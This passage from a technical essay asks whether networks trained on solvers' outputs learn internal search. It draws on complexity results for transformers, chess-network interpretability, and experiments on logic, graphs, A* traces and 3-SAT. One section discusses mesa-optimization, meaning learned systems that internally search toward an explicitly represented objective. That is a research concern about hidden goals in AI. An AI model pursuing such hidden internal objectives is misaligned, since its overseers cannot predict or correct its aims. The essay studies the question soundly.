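Building the tables takes about N steps, the same as one exhaustive search, because 10,321 is the cube root of N. To recover a key, we start from the encrypted message and apply f repeatedly until we reach the end of a stored chain. We then follow that chain from its start to the key that produced the encrypted message. We repeat this for each table. Using a different version of f for each table limits duplication, because two chains in the same table that reach the same key are identical from then on.

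The tables contain N^(2/3) chains, or about 107 million, and take up about a gigabyte. A search through them applies f about as many times, which takes a tenth of a second. If f behaves like a random function, these tables contain somewhat more than half of the keys, and four times as many tables would contain over 95 per cent.

Once the tables exist, each answer takes about ten thousand times fewer steps than the solver needs. Premise 4 is therefore false for this solver if it counts only the steps per answer. If it also counts the steps needed to build the tables, they reduce the total only after several keys.

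But ordinary training may not find such tables, because Hellman's method uses knowledge of f, whereas a trained network has only examples. Using the tables also takes up to about 10,000 applications of f in sequence, far more than a network with 100 layers can do before it outputs its first token.

Even with this preparation, the search also becomes impractical as keys get longer. For 128-bit keys, the preparation would take 2^128 steps, and each search would then take about 1.5 billion years at a billion steps a second. A theorem about growing key sizes can describe this trend, but 40-bit keys are still unsafe.

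### What a transformer can do in one pass

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers stays within TC0 when it answers immediately. They assume that the network stores each number with on the order of log n bits, where n is the number of input tokens. That is enough precision to number the positions in the input, which takes 11 bits for 2,048 tokens.

Each layer multiplies, adds and takes weighted averages over the tokens. A threshold circuit of fixed depth can do each of these, however long the input is. The number of layers is also fixed, so a threshold circuit of fixed depth can compute the whole forward pass.

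The precision assumption matters because earlier proofs that transformers can compute anything an ordinary computer can relied on numbers with unlimited precision. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results for transformers that write no intermediate steps place them inside TC0. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) describes the limit in another way: any transformer with logarithmic precision can be rewritten as a sentence of first-order logic, extended with a way to say "for most positions".

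If TC0 is smaller than P, a transformer cannot solve in one pass some problems that ordinary programs solve quickly. Merrill and Sabharwal list systems of linear equations and Horn satisfiability, in which each clause has at most one unnegated variable. Horn clauses can express rules such as "if a and b are true, then c is true". A program solves these formulas by applying the rules until nothing new follows, but each conclusion may depend on a long series of earlier ones. As with the word problem for S5, a transformer could then fail on a log that took little computation to produce.

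No such assumption is needed to show that these transformers cannot compute the permanent. Merrill and Sabharwal cite a 1999 proof by Eric Allender that the permanent is outside a restricted form of TC0, and the logic result shows that these transformers can compute only functions within that form.

Merrill and Sabharwal stress that these limits apply only to large enough inputs, and that a transformer might easily solve the same problems when n is small. The limits therefore don't give a length at which a particular network must start to fail. They also concern exact solutions, although some extend to approximate ones.

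### What written steps add

A transformer that writes out intermediate steps can compute more than one that answers directly, because it runs all its layers again for each new token, with the tokens it has already written as input. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows how a transformer's computational power grows with the number of intermediate steps.

| Steps written before the answer | What the transformer can solve |
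|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| On the order of n | Only problems solvable in roughly n² time and n memory |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

The transformer can use these steps to simulate an ordinary program by recording changes to the program's state and memory. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) gives the known relation for any number of steps r. With on the order of r written steps, a transformer can do whatever a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, can do in r steps. Conversely, a Turing machine can simulate a transformer's r written steps in about r² + n² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors.

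Together with the time hierarchy theorem, this gives a lower bound on the number of tokens a transformer must write to solve some problems. If a transformer writes n² tokens, a Turing machine can do the same work in roughly n⁴ steps. But some problems can be solved in n⁵ steps and not in n⁴, even with an extra logarithmic factor. A transformer that solves such a problem at every size has to write more than n² tokens. As before, the proof covers only contrived problems.

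Simulating a solver step by step is also very slow. If the ten-minute solver's 600 billion steps took one token each, a transformer generating 100 tokens a second would need about 190 years.

### From the amount of computation to the method

Premise 5, that the predictor contains something like an optimizer, doesn't follow from any of these limits. A lower bound applies to every method that gives the right answers, so it can't show which of those methods a network uses.

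A program's running time is a poor guide to whether it compares candidate solutions, and an even poorer guide to whether it has a goal. Suppose each constraint in a problem fixes whether the sum of three binary variables is odd or even. A solver could try assignments and back up when one fails, or it could combine the equations until it can read off each variable's value. The second method takes about n³ steps for n variables and never compares candidate assignments. A program that picks the larger of two numbers does compare candidates by a score, but it takes only one step.

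In *Searching for Search*, NicholasKees and janus (2022) quote a widely used definition from an earlier paper, under which a system is an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented explicitly inside it. A learned system of this kind is often called a mesa-optimizer. They point out that "search" is itself hard to define, since people often narrow a problem by looking at its constraints instead of listing solutions.

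Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, in *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, argue that training may favour search when instances are diverse. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options. Training supplies P bits in total. It spends f(x) of them on building a system that can supply x bits of its own on each instance, and divides the rest among N kinds of instance, each of which needs a different policy. Each instance then receives

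(P − f(x))/N + x bits.

Suppose P is a million and f(x) is 1,000x. Using all of P for fixed heuristics gives 100,000 bits per instance if there are ten kinds of instance, but 100 if there are 10,000. Using all of it for the ability to search gives 1,000 bits per instance in both cases.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. One is that different kinds of instance share nothing useful, which is clearly false of a university's timetables. They also expect a penalty on running time to favour heuristics computed in advance. This matters for a transformer that answers in one pass, because its running time has a hard limit.

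Under their post, one commenter argued that heuristics alone could reach any level of performance on realistic tasks. Another replied with a game in which two players take turns adding "A" or "B" to a string, and a hash function scrambles the string after each turn. After ten turns, the string's first binary digit decides the winner. No simple pattern would seem to help, so a player would have to search.

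But if the game starts from an empty string, a player can face only 1,023 positions, so a table of the best moves would be enough. The same commenter suggested a one-player version that starts from a random string. A table is useless there, but checking every sequence of moves takes only 2,046 hashes. Whether stored knowledge can replace search therefore depends on how often instances repeat or resemble one another.

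A transformer's design also makes some kinds of search awkward. NicholasKees and janus note that a layer can't pass information back to itself. If a search must evaluate several positions one after another in a single pass, the network has to learn the evaluation procedure separately in different layers. They also consider that transformers might use only "a giant bag of heuristics", and conclude that researchers have to look inside the network to find out.

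### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is a chess program whose network learned from a solver's records. The full program uses Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations and visits promising moves more often. The network guides which moves the search explores, and the program plays the most visited one.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied one version of this network without the search. Its developers had trained it on the results of searches that used an earlier network. It has 15 layers and 109 million weights, and it assigns a probability to every legal move in one pass, whereas tree search may run a network hundreds of times for each move.

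The network treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers can examine what it stores at each square. Jenner and colleagues started from 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network solved but a weaker one didn't. They numbered both players' moves in order, so the third move is the player's next move after the opponent's reply.

For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board that affected the best move. They then ran the network on the original board but replaced its stored values for one square, at one layer, with those from the changed board. If this made the network much less likely to choose the correct move, it had been using information stored there.

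At layer 10, replacing the values at the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Leaving out the changed square and the first move's destination, doing the same at the most influential other square lowered them by only 0.55.

In layer 12, one component often carried information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. The network has about 1.5 million numbers that control such connections. When Jenner and colleagues set only the number for this connection to zero, the correct move's log odds fell by over 1.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles. They also trained a simple program to predict the third move's destination from the network's stored values. It was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent when they ran the same test on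 a network with random weights.

This is good evidence that the network uses information about future moves, at least in difficult puzzles it solves. But Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in their experiments and did not test whether the network compares several, which would be closer to search.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that the network compares alternative lines of play. In 609 positions where the network was roughly evenly split between two good moves, disrupting the third move of one line often made it more likely to choose the other line. He also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though those of the seventh were weak. He acknowledges that he can't tell from these results whether the network plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching.

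*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines a newer Leela network, which *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes as imitating recorded search statistics. It compares the 100 internal features that mattered most for each of the network's top two moves. The two sets overlapped by only 7 per cent on average, which suggests that the network evaluates candidate moves largely in parallel. Some separation is expected, however, because the network computes each move's score from its start and end squares.

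One of Lin and colleagues' positions suggests that the network does not search systematically. White could give checkmate in one move, but the network gave that move a probability of 28.8 per cent and gave another move a higher one. When they removed a white pawn that seemed irrelevant to the checkmate, the probability of the checkmating move rose to 91.7 per cent. A program that tried every legal move would find the checkmate with or without the pawn.

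Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found thousands of similar failures in the network that Jenner and colleagues studied. They converted the values stored after each layer into move probabilities to see what the network would have played if it had stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer favoured the correct move but the final output didn't. The signs of look-ahead were still present, and the same kind of simple program predicted the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy.

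The network usually replaced a forcing move, often a sacrifice, with a quieter one. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted its stored values to put less weight on the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of these puzzles. They conclude that a learned preference for safe play had overridden the result of look-ahead.

The solver would not have made the same mistakes. Sandmann and colleagues ran these puzzles through the search used to produce training data, and it gave the correct move 93.1 per cent of its visits on average. They think such positions probably never appeared in training, so a preference that worked well on ordinary positions could persist.

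The network has a second output, which estimates the chance of winning from a given position. In 97 per cent of these puzzles, this estimate was better after the correct move than after the move the network chose. In those puzzles, an optimizer that scored each legal move with this estimate would have ranked the correct move above the network's choice.

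## What networks trained on solvers' answers have learned

Researchers can test the imitation argument in three ways. They can test a network on instances from a different distribution than its training data, check whether a network with a low loss also does well at the task itself, or vary how much computation the network can do for each answer. Most of the networks in these experiments are small or date from before 2025, so their failures don't show the limits of current models.

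### Chess without search

Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, chooses its moves by searching through long lines of play. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a transformer could choose moves using far fewer sequential steps. They took the positions from 10 million games on the website Lichess and ran Stockfish for 50 milliseconds on each legal move to estimate the player's chance of winning after it. A single copy of Stockfish would have needed about 24 years to produce the resulting 15.3 billion records.

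Their largest network has 270 million weights in 16 layers. It takes a position and one legal move as input and predicts Stockfish's estimate for that move. To play, a program runs the network on every legal move and picks the one with the highest prediction, without searching any replies.

| Player | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Network with 9 million weights | 2025 | 88.9% |
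| Network with 136 million weights | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Network with 270 million weights | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move (the teacher) | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish, 1.5 seconds per position | 2935 | 100.0% |

These are Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means the stronger player should score about ten times the weaker player's total. The largest network would therefore score about 9 points in 100 games against its teacher. A puzzle counts as solved only if every move in the line is correct. Only 1.33 per cent of the 10,000 puzzle positions appeared in the training data, so memorised positions can't explain the results.

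The largest network reached a Lichess rating of 2895 in fast games against people, which is grandmaster level on that site, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the gap: people resign lost positions while programs play on, the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and programs punish the network's occasional tactical blunders more severely. *Beyond Search-Imitation* argues that the evidence doesn't justify the word "grandmaster", because no one has tested such networks at the slow time controls of classical chess.

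Some of the network's failures came from its input and training targets. It sees only the current position, so it can't detect when a move would repeat a position for the third time, which allows a draw. The training records also gave every forced win a value of 100 per cent, however many moves away checkmate was. In a winning position, the network could therefore switch between plans without finishing the game. To prevent this, the program that played on Lichess ran Stockfish whenever the network's five best moves all had predicted values above 99 per cent. If Stockfish confirmed those values, the program played the move that Stockfish ranked highest among the five. The network's Lichess rating therefore depends partly on Stockfish's search, which the network was meant to replace.

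Ruoss and colleagues also trained small networks on different kinds of records. A network that learned only which move Stockfish chose solved 65.7 per cent of 1,000 puzzles, while one that learned values for every legal move in the same games solved 83.3 per cent. Part of this gain came from the second network having about 30 times as many records, but when the numbers of records were equal, the networks that learned values were still rated about 250 points higher than the one that learned only moves. A predictor may therefore learn less from a log of final answers than from one that also includes the solver's scores for the alternatives.

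The distribution of training positions had an even larger effect. Ruoss and colleagues had removed duplicate positions from the training data. When they instead trained a network on positions at their natural frequency, so that common openings appeared many times, puzzle accuracy fell from 83.3 to 49.9 per cent. Giving Stockfish, the teacher, up to ten times as long per move made no clear difference to puzzle accuracy, which stayed between 83 and 86 per cent.

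This experiment also tests premise 4, that a predictor needs about as much computation as the solver. To choose among 30 legal moves, the largest network does about 1.3 trillion arithmetic operations, counting two per weight for each of the 79 tokens in each evaluation. The teacher takes about 1.5 seconds, or 5.6 billion cycles on a 3.7-gigahertz processor core, so the network does more arithmetic unless the teacher performs more than about 230 operations per cycle. Although the network plays worse than the teacher, it takes fewer sequential steps because it has only 16 layers, and specialised hardware finishes the work in an average of 57 milliseconds.

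### Harder puzzles and newer networks

Ruoss and colleagues plot puzzle accuracy against difficulty without giving exact values. *Beyond Search-Imitation* gives exact values for the newer Leela network that Lin and colleagues examined. Without search, this network solved 93.9 per cent of 100,000 Lichess puzzles, but only 60.0 per cent of 20,000 puzzles rated 2400 or higher. Lichess rates puzzles by how often people solve them. The network was also less accurate on longer forced checkmates.

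| Moves to checkmate | Positions solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% |
| 3 | 92.6% |
| 4 | 77.2% |
| 5 | 58.0% |

The decline is partly because a longer line gives the network more chances to make a mistake, but the first move itself also becomes harder to find as the checkmate gets further away. After a correct first move and the best reply, a mate in five becomes a mate in four. If the resulting positions were like those in the mate-in-four test, the network would find the first move of a mate in five about 75 per cent of the time. The same calculation gives 94 per cent for a mate in three.

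When the network failed a puzzle, the correct move was its second choice 71 per cent of the time, so a short search among its top moves could correct many of these failures. Sandmann and colleagues report a similar effect in the full Leela program, which, given enough search, recovers correct moves that its network had favoured in an intermediate layer but not in its final output.

*Beyond Search-Imitation* also shows how much a network's performance depends on what the loss measures. When a copy of the network was trained further on puzzles alone, its accuracy rose to 96.8 per cent on the full set and 68.0 per cent on the hard set, but its playing strength in whole games fell by about 260 points. Another copy, trained further by playing against itself, improved to 94.9 per cent on puzzles without losing strength.

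*CHSM8* (2026), a paper about chess networks that follow written instructions, re-rates the three networks of Ruoss and colleagues using games against Stockfish. The smallest scored 2403, the middle one 2584 and the largest 2505. Ratings from different sets of opponents aren't directly comparable, but the rankings can be compared, and the largest network had come first in the original tournament. The measured benefit of a bigger network therefore depends partly on the opponents.

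The strongest programs still combine a network with search. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report in *Chessformer* that a new network design added more than 100 rating points to the full Leela program, which then beat Stockfish in major computer chess tournaments. Leela was using search in those games, so its wins don't show that a network alone can match Stockfish.

### Unfamiliar chess positions

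Chess variants test how well a network plays outside its training distribution, whereas a program that searches can use the same method from new positions. In Chess960, players shuffle the pieces on the back row before the game. The smallest network of Ruoss and colleagues had a rating of 2054 against programs in ordinary chess but 1539 in Chess960.

In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network with 270 million weights to predict Stockfish's chosen move. Before training, they removed every position in which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of the game, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. Such positions arise only when a pawn reaches the far side and becomes another piece, and made up under half a per cent of the data. The researchers then tested the network on positions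 of this kind and on stranger ones.

| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary games | 100% | 56.3% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles of the removed kind | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Games with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Two kings, 2–4 rooks and 3–15 knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network followed the rules almost everywhere, but its choice of moves generalized less well. The Chess960 figure overstates the problem, because many opening moves are about equally good and the network can pick a sound move that differs from Stockfish's. Whole games are a better test. In tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network came third of six in ordinary chess and fifth in Chess960. In Horde, where one side has 36 pawns and no king, it came last against versions of a related program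 that supports the variant.

On Lichess, however, its ratings for ordinary chess and Chess960 were almost the same, at 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that its human opponents also rely on memorised openings and familiar patterns, so shuffling the pieces weakens both sides. Stockfish, by contrast, searches the same way in both games.

### A logic problem with two generators

*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses a problem that a short program solves exactly, whereas chess is too complicated for anyone to write down the right answer to every position. Each instance consists of some facts, some rules and a question. For example, the facts might be that Alice is smart and kind, the rules that anyone smart and kind is happy and anyone happy is calm, and the question whether Alice is calm. Answering it takes two steps, one for each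 rule. The instances used up to 30 adjectives, chosen without regard to meaning, and needed up to six steps.

The network was BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. Zhang and colleagues first showed that it could do enough computation for the task. They set its weights by hand so that each layer after the first applied the rules once, and this version solved every instance that needed up to ten steps. Any failure after training would therefore come from what the network had learned.

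Two generators produced the training data. The rule-first generator drew random facts and rules, then computed which statements followed. The label-first generator first assigned which statements would be true, then drew facts and rules consistent with those labels. Both could produce every instance of the problem. The table gives accuracy by the number of steps needed.

| Training data | Test data | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
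|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rule-first | Label-first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Label-first | Label-first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Label-first | Rule-first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |
| Both | Both | 99.9% | 99.8% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| Both | Altered label-first | 98.1% | 92.5% | 65.8% | 55.2% |

Random guessing would be right half the time. The network trained on both kinds of data did well on new examples of each, but it failed again on examples from a label-first generator altered to allow more alternative proofs of each statement.

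Zhang and colleagues attribute these failures to statistical clues. In the rule-first data, for instance, the answer was usually "true" when there were more than 40 rules. Some correlation between the number of rules and the answer is hard to avoid, because adding a rule can make more statements provable but never fewer. The researchers could balance the data so that the number of rules no longer predicted the answer over most of its range. But many other clues remained, and the researchers argue that removing all of them together is infeasible.

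They conclude that BERT had not learned to reason. That fits the network trained on label-first data, which was barely better than a coin toss on two-step problems from the other generator. It fits less well with the network trained on rule-first data, which was still 99.3 per cent accurate on two-step problems from the label-first generator. This network may have learned to apply the rules correctly a few times and relied on clues for longer chains. In either case, near-perfect accuracy on new examples from the training source did not guarantee that the network had learned the full procedure. The same was true of the networks trained on rewritten database queries.

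### Which graphs teach an algorithm

Ordinary programs also quickly solve graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a path of links joins two given points. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) used this problem to study how the compute budget and the training distribution interact.

A simplified transformer with L layers can provably solve connectivity exactly on graphs with a diameter of up to 3^L. The diameter is the largest number of links on the shortest route between any two connected points. Roughly, once two layers have computed which points are within nine links of each other, a third can join three such stretches to cover 27 links, and a fourth can extend this to 81.

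Whether training finds this method depends on the examples. Graphs with diameters small enough for the network to handle push it towards the exact algorithm, while graphs with larger diameters push it towards a cruder rule based on how many links each point has. If most of the training graphs are too large in diameter, the network learns the cruder rule. When Ye and colleagues used only training graphs with diameters the network could handle, both simplified and standard transformers learned the exact algorithm.

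This result complicates the objection that training data contain too many easy instances. For a network with a fixed number of layers, instances that are too hard can harm training, because a crude rule lowers the loss on them and the correct method doesn't.

Accuracy depends on the kind of graph as well as its diameter. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports near-perfect accuracy on grids but poor results on new graphs made of separate chains. It suggests that a network can assign simple coordinates to the points of a grid and infer connections from them, while separate chains have no such simple layout.

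Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained small transformers on a practically unlimited supply of graphs. The networks learned to search when the training distribution was suitable. The researchers traced the computation and found that the network processes all points in a graph at once. For each point, it stores a set of points reachable from it, and each layer expands these sets by combining them. The number of points it can search therefore grows exponentially with the number of layers.

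But the networks found the task harder to learn as graphs grew, and neither adding weights nor having the networks write out intermediate steps fixed this. Saparov and colleagues took this as a sign that larger models alone won't produce robust search. Their experiments support that conclusion for small transformers trained on this task, but don't show what other training methods can achieve.

### Traces of A* search

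A* is a standard program for finding shortest routes. It keeps a list of places to explore and always takes the one with the lowest total of distance travelled so far and estimated distance remaining. Its trace records each place it adds to the list or finishes exploring, together with those two numbers.

In 2024 Lucas Lehnert and colleagues at Meta trained transformers on A* traces for mazes and for Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Networks that learned to write the trace before the solution did much better than networks that learned only solutions, even when those were several times larger and trained on ten times as much data. To shorten the traces, the researchers then had the network write several for each puzzle, kept the shortest one that led to an optimal solution, and trained the network further on those. The final network found optimal solutions to 93.7 per cent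 of new Sokoban puzzles, using up to 26.8 per cent fewer search steps than the original A* program.

In this experiment, the network needed fewer search steps than A*, the solver it had learned from, contrary to a strict reading of premise 4. But each step took many tokens, so the network still did far more arithmetic than A*.

*Beyond Semantics* (Stechly and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the improvement came from learning to carry out the search by swapping the traces between problems. In the altered training data, each problem kept its own correct solution, but the trace before it belonged to another problem. Networks trained on these irrelevant traces consistently wrote invalid traces, yet they performed about as well as networks trained on the correct ones, and often better on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

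These networks learned to produce correct solutions after steps unrelated to those solutions, which shows that low loss on the trace is distinct from success at the task. This doesn't contradict the theory of learning from traces, which proves that suitable correct traces can be enough, not that they are necessary. One possible explanation is that any tokens written before the answer, even irrelevant ones, give the network more passes in which to compute it.

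*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) proposes another explanation, that the network may benefit from any consistent pattern in the training data. It also warns that networks trained on correct traces don't always write valid ones. In a maze, a program can check whether the written steps follow the rules of A* and lead to the stated solution. The traces of general language models are much harder to check because they have no fixed format.

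### Predicting one decision inside a solver

A predictor can also replace just one slow part of a solver. Integer programming is linear programming in which the variables must be whole numbers. If the best plan for a bakery would be 3.5 cakes, a solver splits the problem into one case with at most 3 cakes and another with at least 4, and continues with each. There are often many variables it could split on, and a poor choice can make the search much longer.

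Strong branching tests each possible split by solving a linear program for each of the two resulting cases, then picks the split that narrows the search most. With 100 candidate variables, one decision can require 200 linear programs. This usually leads to a small search, but each decision takes so long that solvers use strong branching sparingly.

In 2019 Maxime Gasse and colleagues trained a network to predict strong branching's choices from the variables and constraints of the current problem. On several families of problems, a solver finished sooner with the network than with its own hand-designed rule, even on instances much larger than the training ones. Researchers later reduced the computation needed to run the network. One method uses the large network only for the first decision and a much smaller one for the rest of the search.

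These experiments test the compute budget, and they give the clearest case in which premise 4 fails. The network replaces up to hundreds of linear programs with one prediction that takes little compute, and it is useful even when it doesn't reproduce strong branching exactly. But the prediction only guides the solver's search. A bad prediction makes the solver take longer to reach a correct answer, whereas a network that predicts the final answer directly has no solver to correct its mistakes.

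### Language models on random 3-SAT

General language models aren't trained mainly on one solver's log, but researchers can test them on the same problems. In *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) tested five models on random 3-SAT formulas with up to ten variables. In one version, the models received the formula as a list of numbers. In another, each clause became a person's food preferences, and the models had to choose a menu that satisfied everyone.

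The study varied the ratio of clauses to variables, which changes the distribution of formulas. The accuracy of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 fell to around 10 per cent near the threshold of about 4.27, where backtracking programs take longest, but was much higher at lower and higher ratios. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model that writes many intermediate steps before answering, was more accurate near the threshold than the other models were on easy formulas.

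The other four models struggled partly because fewer assignments satisfied the formulas with more clauses. A random assignment satisfies a random formula with ten variables and ten clauses about one time in four, but with 43 clauses, near the threshold, only about one time in 310. The four models were more accurate when a larger share of assignments satisfied the formula, as we would expect if they were partly guessing. R1's accuracy hardly depended on this share.

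In its intermediate steps, GPT-4o set variables one after another without going back. R1 often searched like a backtracking program, looking for forced values, backing up after contradictions and trying other branches. It also wrote more tokens, and so used more compute, on the harder formulas near the threshold. But it sometimes stopped before exploring every branch, overlooked a clause, or treated a variable as fixed after undoing that choice.

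R1 is built on the same underlying model as DeepSeek V3, with additional training by reinforcement learning. Hazra and colleagues suggest that this training taught R1 to organise its search better than predicting text alone would have. The large performance gap between the two models supports this but doesn't isolate the cause, because R1 also writes much longer answers.

The formulas were far too small to test how computation grows with size. An ordinary program can check every assignment of ten variables almost instantly, and good satisfiability programs handle thousands of variables. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores don't show what later reasoning models can do.

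### Probable and improbable answers

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "cat" becomes "png". The decoding procedure is the same whatever the message contains. Yet *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words, but only 13 per cent when it was improbable.

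This experiment tests the distribution, but the loss helps explain the result. Suppose a network's reading of the coded letters favours a rare word over a common one by four to one, but the common word appears 100 times as often in ordinary text. Together, the evidence favours the common word by 25 to one. Choosing the common word keeps the average loss low on ordinary text, but it gives a wrong answer whenever the message contains the rare word. A network that decoded every letter with certainty would not need word frequencies.

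GPT-4 was also better at decoding messages encoded with a shift of 13, which is common on the internet, than with a shift of 2, which is rare. The difference remained after McCoy and colleagues accounted for the length and probability of the text.

*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) reports that with ordinary prompts, GPT-4 decoded no messages correctly for most of the 25 possible shifts. Prompting it to work through the message in writing, step by step, raised its average accuracy to 32 per cent.

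In a follow-up later in 2024, McCoy's group tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks. But it was still more accurate when the answer was probable or the task was common, and it used fewer intermediate tokens in those cases.
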